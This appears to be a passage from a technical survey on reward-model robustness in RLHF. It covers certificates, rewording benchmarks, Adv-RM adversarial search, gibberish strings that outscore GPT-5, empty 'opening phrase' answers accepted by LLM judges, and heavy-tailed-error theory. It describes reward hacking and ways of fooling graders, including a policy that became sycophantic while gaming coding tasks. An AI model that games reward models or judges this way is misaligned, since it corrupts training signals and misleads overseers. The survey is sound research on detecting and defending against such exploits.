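The idea behind deletion smoothing also works for a scalar reward. The derivation below is not from the papers above, although CERT-ED has a similar two-sided bound for class probabilities.

Fix a prompt and suppose that the reward model gives every text, including fragments, a score between 0 and R. Let g(y) be its mean score after deleting each token of the response y independently with probability p, while leaving the prompt intact. Let y′ be a response k edits away from y. Use the same random choices for the tokens that y and y′ share, and a single choice for each substituted token and its replacement. With probability p^k, the deletions remove every token that differs. The two remnants are then identical and get the same score. Otherwise their scores differ by at most R. Hence

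|g(y) − g(y′)| ≤ R(1 − p^k).

| Tokens deleted | 1 edit | 5 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50R | 0.97R | 1.00R | 1.00R |
| 90% | 0.10R | 0.41R | 0.65R | 0.88R |
| 99% | 0.01R | 0.05R | 0.10R | 0.18R |

The Lipschitz constant of g in edit distance is therefore at most R(1 − p) for any original reward model. Smoothing with p = 0.95 guarantees a constant of at most R/20, which we can't assume for an ordinary reward model.

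Improving the bound requires knowing more about the reward model. Suppose y′ is y with k words replaced, and the model gives R to any text containing at least one of the replaced words and 0 to all other texts. If those words appear nowhere else in y or y′, g(y) is R(1 − p^k) and g(y′) is 0.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows for images that the distribution of scores around an input gives stronger certificates than their average alone. The same is true for text. Suppose g(y) is 0.5R, p is 0.9 and y′ is five edits away from y. The average alone guarantees only that g(y′) is at least 0.09R. If we also know that every remnant of y scores 0.5R, the guarantee rises to about 0.30R, because all the edited tokens disappear in 59% of cases and what remains still scores 0.5R.

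Calculating g exactly would require scoring every possible remnant, but sampling can estimate it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average score of 1,000 random remnants is within 0.043R of g(y) with 95% confidence. Training needs only one random remnant per response. The policy gradient is linear in the reward, so a single score gives a gradient that is correct on average, though noisier. A policy could therefore train on a smoothed reward with no more reward-model calls than usual. Best-of-N would need more samples, because picking the highest of many noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance.

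*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) also certifies a single real-valued output, but by adding Gaussian noise to continuous inputs. For text, that would mean adding noise to the token vectors. A certificate would cover a one-word substitution only if its radius exceeded the distance between the two words' vectors.

### The price of reading a tenth of the text

When each word is removed with probability p = 0.9, the reward model receives about 20 words of a 200-word answer. A decisive "not" is missing from 90% of these shortened answers, and 99% are missing the "not", the verb it negates, or both.

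The certificate requires this insensitivity. On a 10-point scale, changing one word can move the smoothed score by at most 1 point, so a correct answer has at most a 73% chance of beating the same answer with a decisive word changed. Even reaching 73% would require the original model's score to move from 0 to 10 whenever that word survives.

Smoothing works less well on longer arguments. If checking a line of arithmetic takes ten tokens, the reward model needs all ten, and they survive together in only one of every ten billion remnants. A smoothed reward therefore could not judge whether a proof is valid, though it could still judge topic, tone or spam, because the evidence for those repeats throughout the text.

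Smoothing is more promising against short phrases that raise a score without improving the answer. When each token is deleted with probability p = 0.99, adding ten tokens can raise the smoothed score by at most 0.10R, whatever the tokens are. But optimization may rewrite the whole response. If it makes 50 edits per response on average, the mean smoothed score could change by as much as 0.99R at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99 the limit is 0.39R, but the reward model then sees only two words of a 200-word answer on average.

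### Stable scores can be wrong

A certificate bounds how much a score can change near a text, but does not show whether the score is right. For example, a reward model that scores every text R/2 has a perfect certificate at every radius but is useless.

When Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalized the Lipschitz constant heavily in their LipsLev experiments on SST-2, verified accuracy at one edit rose to 55.7%, compared with about 7% to 11% for their usual method. But the penalized model was almost constant, and always predicting the more common class would also have scored 55.7%.

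Certified accuracy also assumes that the correct answer stays the same throughout the certified region. This is reasonable for malware if an attacker's edits leave the harmful code working, but it often fails for language. Huang and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier certified against one-word changes to the first sentence gives the other two the same label, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. The CluCERT results on mathematical problems have the same difficulty. A radius of one word covers a change from 5 apples to 7, so a valid certificate would prove that the model gives the same answer to two problems with different solutions.

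Suppose people check a response y and find that a reward model's smoothed score for it is exactly right. The reward error of a response k edits away is then at most R(1 − p^k) plus the difference between the two responses' true rewards. Smoothing makes the first term small but does not affect the second, which can be as large as R after one edit. Smoothing therefore reduces L_model but not L_true in the earlier Wasserstein guarantee.

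A certificate can imply that a reward model's error extends to many similar answers. Suppose the model overrates a flattering answer by 0.5R, and the certificate guarantees that one edit changes the model's score by at most 0.1R. Then the model also overrates every one-edit variant whose true reward is no higher than the original's, by at least 0.4R. An optimizer that misses the original answer can still find one of these variants.

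### Certificates for reward models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published certificate that bounds how much a score from a reward model or language model judge can change when someone edits the response.

The only certificate found for reward models covers changes to the model rather than to the text. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from how training uses scores. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that reverses an advantage's sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

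Write the reward model's final linear map as w·h + b, where h is the vector that summarizes the prompt and response. The advantage of response j is then A_j = w·(h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average vector. Changing w by a vector of length τ changes the advantage by at most τ‖h_j − h̄‖. The sign is therefore safe as long as w moves by less than

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of the errors in w that it guards against. Responses with fragile signs count for less, and if Δ_j is smaller than ε, the update for that response changes direction. Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and instruction following, with a stronger reward model as the judge. In most settings it had a higher win rate than the alternatives, including averaging over several reward models.

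The certificate is exact for changes to w, but it treats h as correct. If the reward model's vectors for a correct and an incorrect proof are nearly the same, no small change to w can separate them. The certificate also does not cover edits to a response, because these change h.

Ranking models in search engines are a closer parallel, since they score documents for a query much as a reward model scores responses to a prompt. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) averages a ranking model over random word substitutions and certifies when swapping words for similar ones cannot move a document into the top K results. Adapted to best-of-N with K = 1, the method could prove that swapping a few words cannot turn a losing response into the winner. The proof would cover only the listed substitutions, and the winner could be a bad response even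 before any words are swapped.

Other work uses similar language for a different kind of guarantee. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses unreliable judges to certify language models through a statistical test with a limited false-positive rate, but it does not limit how much a judge's score can change when the text is edited. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests statistically whether reward models keep their preferences under changes such as synonyms, translation and formatting. *reWordBench* (2025) and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) train reward models to withstand such changes, but do not prove a limit on the effect of edits they did not test.

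## How reward models respond to rewording and to adversarial search

No published certificate limits how much a reward model's score can change, so the evidence comes from experiments, which test two assumptions. The first is that rewording a response without changing its meaning should hardly change its score (stability). The second is that no text should score far above its true reward (a small worst-case error). Each assumption needs its own evidence, because a reworded answer keeps the meaning of the original, while a badly overrated text may not resemble any normal answer.

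### Rewording the same content

*reWordBench* starts from RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The researchers applied 28 transformations that should not change which response is better, and counted how often a reward model still ranked the better one first. Guessing would give 50%. They tested ten of the best reward models of late 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven output a score, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one.

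Nine of the transformations use fixed templates, such as extra spaces around punctuation. Ten imitate noise that occurs in practice, such as paraphrases and typing errors. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models, all from the open reward model developer Skywork, before and after some of these transformations.

| Change | 8B scoring model | 27B scoring model | 70B judge |
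|---|---|---|---|
| Random web address added | 92% → 89% | 85% → 83% | 93% → 93% |
| One word deleted | 91% → 89% | 83% → 79% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Both programs commented as bad | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
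| Right program commented as bad, wrong one as good | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

Comments have no effect on what a program does. When both programs carried the same negative comment on every line, two of these three models ranked them as well as before. When the comments favoured the wrong program, all three usually preferred that program. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% accuracy on this test, and one of them dropped from 96% to 10%.

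In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always presents its final answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping the formats doesn't change the mathematics, but it lowered these models' accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points, as the mathematics row shows, so they had probably learned to reward the format itself. High accuracy on the original texts also didn't reliably predict high accuracy on the altered ones. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

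Some of the drop in accuracy under paraphrase may be legitimate, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. A language model wrote them, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. For word deletion and two other transformations, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, but Frias's reversed instructions would easily pass that threshold. Look-alike letters avoid this problem because a reader sees the same text, and they lowered the accuracy of these three models more than paraphrasing did.

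A reversed ranking also gives only limited information about the scores. Suppose the better response leads by m points before the change and trails afterwards. The two scores together must have moved by more than m, so at least one moved by more than m/2. If m was tiny, the reversal is weak evidence of instability. Two scores can also move a long way together without changing order, and some of the tested transformations changed scores a lot while hardly affecting accuracy. KL-regularized training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so accuracy alone can understate the problem.

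*Reward Auditor* therefore measured confidence, the probability that a reward model gives to the better response winning. It tested 26 reward models under ten kinds of change, using chat responses from the RM-Bench dataset. Replacing key words in the responses with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 models, and translating the responses into another language lowered that of 22. For synonyms, the average drop was modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.45 standard deviations of the change in confidence. Changes to the prompt, such as typing errors, generally had less effect. The models were more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, although *reWordBench* shows that misleading comments can make reward models fail on code too.

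The researchers then checked whether this instability affects training. They took five stable and five unstable reward models and trained two policies with each, one on ordinary text and one on text that contained the changes. GPT-5 compared the two policies and was told to ignore differences in style. The more unstable the reward model, the worse the policy trained on changed text did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This correlation is strong, but it comes from ten reward models and a training environment that deliberately included the changes they handled badly.

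*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) proposes a cleaner test for reward models that judge robots. The model scores a single recorded movement against several wordings of the same goal. The movement is the same each time, so if the wordings are equivalent, any difference between the scores is an error.

The results for text show that most of the models tested do not give similar scores to texts with similar meanings. These models must have a large Lipschitz constant under any distance that puts paraphrases close together. They could still have a small one under edit distance, where paraphrases are usually far apart.

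### Training on paraphrases

The *reWordBench* researchers also tried to train the instability away. They paraphrased each response y in a training set to get y′, and minimized

(r(x, y) − s)² + α·(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where s is the human rating of y and α sets the penalty for scoring the two versions differently. With α = 10, accuracy changed as follows.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard training, original → altered | With the penalty, original → altered |
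|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop by a quarter to a half, even though most of the transformations were unlike anything in the training data. But part of this reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original texts. On the altered texts, the penalized model's accuracy rose 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell 2 in the fourth. For paraphrases, the drop shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4 on ordinary chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on harder chat.

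The penalized model was also a somewhat better target for optimization. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and in some tests also trained a policy on the picks. A language model judge preferred the penalized model's results in up to 59% of cases. When the researchers compared only responses of nearly equal length, to rule out a bias towards long answers, the judge still preferred the penalized model's results in 52% to 58% of cases.

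A paraphrase penalty makes a reward model less sensitive to wording, but a good reward model must also change its score sharply when one word makes an answer wrong. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained for both. They had a language model rewrite responses to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to rank the two versions correctly. They also attached pairs of responses to an unrelated question and trained the reward model to treat them as equal, since neither response answers it.

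*reWordBench* was not yet public, so the evaluation used a reconstruction with 23 transformations. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the new method scored 72.7% on the altered texts, compared with 60.0% for standard training and 64.7% for an earlier robust method. It did better than both on 21 of the 23 transformations. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, all three models scored between 74% and 75.2%, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the difference.

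The new model was still far from stable. By Srivastava and colleagues' measure, its accuracy was 19.8% lower on the altered texts than on the originals, compared with 21.5% lower for the earlier robust method. Most of its advantage over that method therefore came from ranking responses better in general.

### Searching for overrated responses

Rewording tests use changes that researchers chose in advance, whereas an optimizer searches for any text that scores highly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) imitated this search in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* with their Adv-RM method. They trained a language model to write responses that the target reward model would score above average and a second reward model would score very low. An attack succeeds if the target ranks such a response above another response that a judge ranks higher.

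| Target | People as judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Synonym replacement, people as judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

All three targets were among the best on RewardBench. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 83% when people judged and 24% when Llama 405B judged. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool language model judges too, so those judges could understate the success rate. The human results are more convincing, but they come from four annotators and 50 samples per method, with standard errors of about 5 points where the rate was below 100%.

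Another Adv-RM experiment used a reward model as the true reward, as in the gold-and-proxy experiment of Gao and colleagues. To count as a success, a response had to score above average on the target reward model but nearly two standard deviations below average on the true reward. Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt. Ordinary optimization succeeded on 1.3%, even when run for three times as long as was best for the true reward, and much of its output was still decent text with quirks such as excessive formatting. So a normal training run may not find a reward model's large errors.

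Synonym replacement rarely succeeded, even with many versions of each response. This is poor evidence of stability, because swapping a few synonyms usually leaves an answer about as good as before, so its true reward falls little even if the score changes a lot.

The three reward models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. The method partly explains this, because the search that attacked the 340-billion-parameter model used the 70-billion-parameter one as its second reward model and kept that model's score low. The failure of attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model to transfer to the larger one is better evidence that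 their weaknesses differ, because that search used a different second model.

If two reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them could signal an error. Bukharin and colleagues found that this works only when the disagreement is large. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the true reward among the attack responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. A search based on disagreement will also miss any text that both models overrate.

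### High scores for gibberish

Adv-RM produces readable text, but in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched among strings of tokens that form no language. They used reinforcement learning, with only the target model's score as feedback. They attacked two reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama model had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They used two search settings, which differed in how they turned the searching model's output into nonsense. They scored eight strings for each of 100 prompts and compared them with GPT-5's answers.

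| Text | Llama model, mean score | Llama model, share above GPT-5 | Qwen model, mean score | Qwen model, share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Search, setting 1 | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Search, setting 2 | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Unlike the Adv-RM results, these don't depend on a judge's opinion, since we only have to accept that a coherent answer is better than gibberish. In setting 2, the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points on average on the Llama model. The gibberish has the lower true reward, so for some prompt the reward errors of the two texts differ by at least 26.3 points. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, but whatever level we choose, at least one of the two errors is half that difference or more, so the worst-case error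 is at least 13 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 26.3-point lead for the gibberish gives GPT-5's answer about 4 chances in a trillion of winning.

None of the 800 random strings outscored GPT-5's answer on the Llama model, so the reward model does not overrate all unfamiliar text. From this result, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 270 random strings would outscore it. The true share could be 1 in 300 or far less than 1 in a trillion, and 800 samples are too few to tell which.

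The search still found such strings because the score guided it. In setting 2, the searching model's outputs initially had a mean score of −18.15, and about 1% of them beat GPT-5. Training raised the mean to +43.78 and the share that beat GPT-5 to 100%. As with the rare nonsense response in the earlier example, an error can be too rare for testers to notice and still determine the result of optimization.

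However, the search had no KL penalty to discourage text that the reference policy almost never produces. The study therefore shows that the worst-case error is large, but not that ordinary RLHF would encounter it. It also does not cover the private reward models that companies use to train their main products, which may be more or less robust than these public ones.

### Local instability and distant error

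A reward model can give gibberish a score of +43.78 without being jagged. If the gibberish and GPT-5's answer each have at most 2,048 tokens, which was the limit for the search, at most 2,048 edits separate them. The 26.3-point difference between their scores could then come from an average change of only 0.013 points per edit. The model's scores ranged over at least 60 points in this study, so a function that changed this slowly would be extremely smooth in edit distance.

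Zhang and colleagues cut the setting 1 responses short at various lengths and scored what remained. In the steepest rise they report, the mean score went from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to over +30 at 2,048, an increase of more than 23 points, or about 0.09 points per added token. A single token could have caused the whole jump, but measurements 256 tokens apart can't show whether one did.

Smoothness in edit distance gives little protection when an optimizer can rewrite the whole response, since a large error can build up over thousands of small edits. A reward model can also lack smoothness and still have a small worst-case error. Suppose a coin toss sets the reward error of each text to either +0.5 or −0.5. A single edit could then change the score by a full point without changing the quality, but the worst-case error would be only 0.5.

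Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had large errors but no obvious instability. *Reward Auditor* found no significant loss of confidence under any of its ten changes, but Adv-RM succeeded against the same model in every case that people judged. Passing those ten tests doesn't prove stability either, since the next version of the model also passed them but lost 15 points under paraphrase in *reWordBench*.

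### Judges that accept empty answers

Some training uses a language model as a judge that reads the question, a reference answer and the response, and replies yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of this kind that collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only a stock opening phrase, but the judge kept marking them correct. Ordinary training exposed this serious error in the judge without a deliberate search for one.

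Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on questions from five datasets of mathematics and general reasoning. They gave the judges ten responses that contained no answer, each a single character or a short opening phrase.

| Judge | Wrongly accepted, average | Wrongly accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
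| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. When a judge wrongly accepts a response, the score is 1 and the true reward is 0, which is the largest error a yes-or-no judge can make. Bounding the scores limits the size of this error but doesn't make it rare.

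The study also found direct evidence of local instability in General-Verifier, a specialized judge. The judge accepted one single-character response for 66.8% of the problems in MATH, a dataset of high-school mathematics, and a different single-character response for only 1.3%. Replacing one character with the other therefore reversed its verdict on at least 65% of the problems, although both responses were worthless. When distance is measured in character edits, this judge has the largest Lipschitz constant that its scores allow.

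Using more computation did not reliably lower the rate. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models were not consistently better either. Within the Qwen family, judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with fairly low rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

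### Retraining on the failures

The last row of the table shows the result of a simple remedy. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 worked solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses. The retrained judge hardly ever accepted an empty answer, and its agreement with people stayed about the same (0.90, compared with 0.91 without the fragments, where 1 is perfect agreement). But fine-tuning on the ordinary examples alone had already cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so the fragments mainly removed the remaining bad cases.

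Bukharin and colleagues did something similar for scoring models, adding about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response as the winner and an Adv-RM response as the loser, and training a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same kind of search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In the version with a known true reward, the best quality was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that overoptimization began later, so the timing of when to stop training matters less. The procedure took three times as much computation as standard RLHF, and adding many more attack responses made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike.

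An adversarial search covers only the kinds of text it can produce, so a reward model's worst-case error may still be large when the search stops finding failures. Adv-RM, for example, does not explore the region where Zhang and colleagues found their gibberish. They did not attack a reward model retrained with Adv-RM, so we don't know how well its robustness extends to such text.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* combined several kinds of adversarial training. With Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters, training against the hardened reward models tended to produce less KL divergence per token than training against the original one. A language model judge preferred one of the resulting policies to the untrained model in 57.7% of comparisons. The researchers interpret the lower divergence as a sign that the policies exploited the reward models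 less. It could also mean that the hardened models' scores vary less between responses, which Razin and colleagues showed slows training.

Other methods correct a reward model after it has been trained. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five strong reward models and found that known biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found new biases related to the order of answers and the style of particular language models. A simple linear correction inside the reward model reduced some of these biases but not others.

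*HARVE* (2026) edits the weight vector w in the reward model's final linear map w·h. It uses a small set of matched good and deceptive responses to find the directions in h associated with known tricks, then removes the part of w along those directions. This made eight reward models more robust, without further training, on a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of trick. The edit changes a score only through the part of h along the removed directions, so a text that is overrated for some other reason stays overrated.

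Exploits that seldom transfer from one reward model to another may still share features within a single model, which would let a detector catch some exploits it was not trained on. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to exploit a fixed reward model and a detector to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal vectors. A policy trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although its training did not directly reward sycophancy. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others.

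## The tails of the reward error

A search can find texts that a reward model badly overrates, but if those texts are improbable enough under the reference policy, a policy that stays close to it will seldom write them. The key property is how quickly reward errors become rare under the reference policy as they get larger. A condition on this rate can be stated without defining a distance between texts, because it concerns the distribution of a single number, the reward error e = r − r\* of a response drawn from the reference policy.

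### Light and heavy tails

The tail of the error e is the probability P(e > t) for large t. The error is light-tailed if the average of exp(s·e) is finite for some s > 0, which makes the tail shrink at least exponentially fast. It is heavy-tailed if exp(s·t)·P(e > t) grows without limit for every s > 0, so the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

A stronger form of light tail gives the cleanest results. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if

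log E_ref[exp(s(e − ē))] ≤ s²σ²/2 for every s,

where ē is the mean error under the reference policy. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. The condition implies that the error exceeds its mean by t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ). Sub-Gaussian tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and tails with θ below 1 are heavy. Power laws are heavier still. The table shows how large an error occurs once in a given number of responses.

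| P(e > t) | Once in 100 | Once in 10,000 | Once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−t²) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| exp(−t) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| exp(−√t) | 21 | 85 | 191 |
| t^(−2) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

### The square-root bound

The Donsker–Varadhan formula turns a tail condition into a guarantee. For any function f of the response and any policy π at KL divergence D from the reference policy,

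E_π[f] ≤ D + log E_ref[exp(f)].

This follows from the earlier proof of the optimal KL-regularized policy, with λ = 1 and f in place of the score. Now let f be s(e − ē) for some s > 0. If the error is sub-Gaussian, dividing by s gives

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ D/s + sσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at s = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D). So a policy at KL divergence D can raise the mean error by at most σ√(2D), whatever algorithm produced it.

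*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024; a later version adds Nitsure as an author) proved this bound for the reward model's score. The bound explains why Gao and colleagues saw scores rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. For somewhat heavier, exponential-like tails, the bound becomes σ√(2D) + cD, where the constant c depends on the tail.

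To check the bound, suppose best-of-100 sampling uses a score that is pure normal noise with standard deviation σ. The KL divergence is at most log 100 − 0.99, or 3.6 nats, so the bound is 2.69σ. The true average of the largest of 100 normal draws is 2.51σ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the bound is exact for KL-regularized training on normally distributed scores.

The scale σ can be much larger than the error's standard deviation. In the earlier example with three responses, the error is 10 for the rare nonsense response and 0 for the others. Its standard deviation is 0.32, but the smallest valid σ is about 2.7. At λ = 0.5, the bound on the rise in mean error is 9.15, and the actual rise is 8.82. In general, a single error of size M with a small probability q requires a scale of about M/√(2·log(1/q)), which falls slowly as the error becomes rarer. An error of 10 that occurs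 once in a trillion responses still requires σ = 1.35.

This formula also shows how a reward model can have a huge worst-case error and still satisfy the condition. For example, a σ of 0.6 allows the model to overrate gibberish by 26 points if the reference policy's total probability of writing it is below exp(−1000).

For the true reward, the bound means that

gain in true reward ≥ gain in score − σ√(2D).

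Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. The score then has standard deviation 1.41, and the highest-scoring policy at divergence D raises it by 1.41√(2D). The inequality guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.41√(2D), and it actually rises by 0.71√(2D). If the score rises by less than σ√(2D), the inequality does not guarantee any improvement in true reward.

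### What heavy tails allow

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that no such bound exists for heavy tails. Its Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there are other distributions with an arbitrarily large mean at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. The proof raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. The resulting KL divergence is about (c/t)·log(1/P(X > t)) nats, which goes to zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy.

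If X follows a Pareto distribution with P(X > t) = t^(−2) for t ≥ 1, values above 10,000 have probability 10^(−8) and average 20,000. Raising their probability to 0.001 adds about 20 to the mean, with a KL divergence of only 0.001·log(100,000) − 0.001, or about 0.01 nats. Even with λ = 100, the KL penalty would be about 1 point. A higher threshold allows a larger gain with less divergence. For example, raising the probability of values above a million to 0.0001 adds 200 to the mean with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. By contrast, raising the mean by 20 requires at least 17 nats for an exponential distribution with mean 1 and at least 200 nats for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

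Theorem 2 shows that when the tails are light, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how much the mean can rise, and this possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. The result still holds when a model generates text token by token, because the construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, and next-token probabilities can be chosen to produce any distribution over whole responses.

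Together these theorems give the result that the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Their true reward stays close to the reference policy's, because Theorem 2 applies to the true reward. The result is catastrophic in the sense that the score can rise without limit while the text gets no better, but the theorems do not imply that the text gets worse.

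The result shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that many other policies also score highly, so which one training finds depends on how it proceeds. The KL penalty cannot determine this, because with a heavy-tailed score the sum Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every λ, and the penalized objective has no maximum. Recent guarantees do not cover this case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), for example, assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

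### When the true reward keeps growing

Theorem 4 gives the positive result. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The weight exp(r/λ) is the product of exp(r\*/λ) and exp(e/λ), so independence gives the optimal policy's true reward the same distribution as if training had used the true reward itself.

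But the theorem needs a stronger condition than light tails. Suppose P(e > t) = exp(−t) and the true reward is normal. A policy can scale up the error so that its mean is m, without changing the true reward. The score rises by m − 1 and the KL divergence is m − 1 − log m. For any λ of 1 or less, the score minus the penalty grows without limit as m increases, with no gain in true reward. The argument for Theorem 4 works if the tails shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

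Kwa and colleagues also studied the average true reward among responses that score above a threshold t, without a KL penalty. Selecting responses this way resembles best-of-N with a large N. They again assumed that the error and the true reward are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, suitably regular, and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average returns to its reference level as t grows (Theorem 5). If the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit (Theorem 6).

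For example, if the error is Pareto and the true reward is normal, a score above 100 could come from a large error, with probability about 1 in 10,000, or from a true reward near 100, with probability around exp(−5000). Nearly every response that scores above 100 therefore does so because of its error, and its true reward is ordinary.

### A penalty that reacts to rare texts

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

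D_α = log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α] / (α − 1).

Rényi divergence raises the probability ratio to a power, so it increases sharply when rare texts become much more likely. The first Pareto shift above has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in score for every tail in their family, which includes heavy tails but not power laws. An order-2 limit still allows unlimited gains in the Pareto example because its variance is infinite.

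They tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, with a small reward model for training and a stronger one to stand in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the order of the scores. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a larger penalty.

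### Measurements of real reward models

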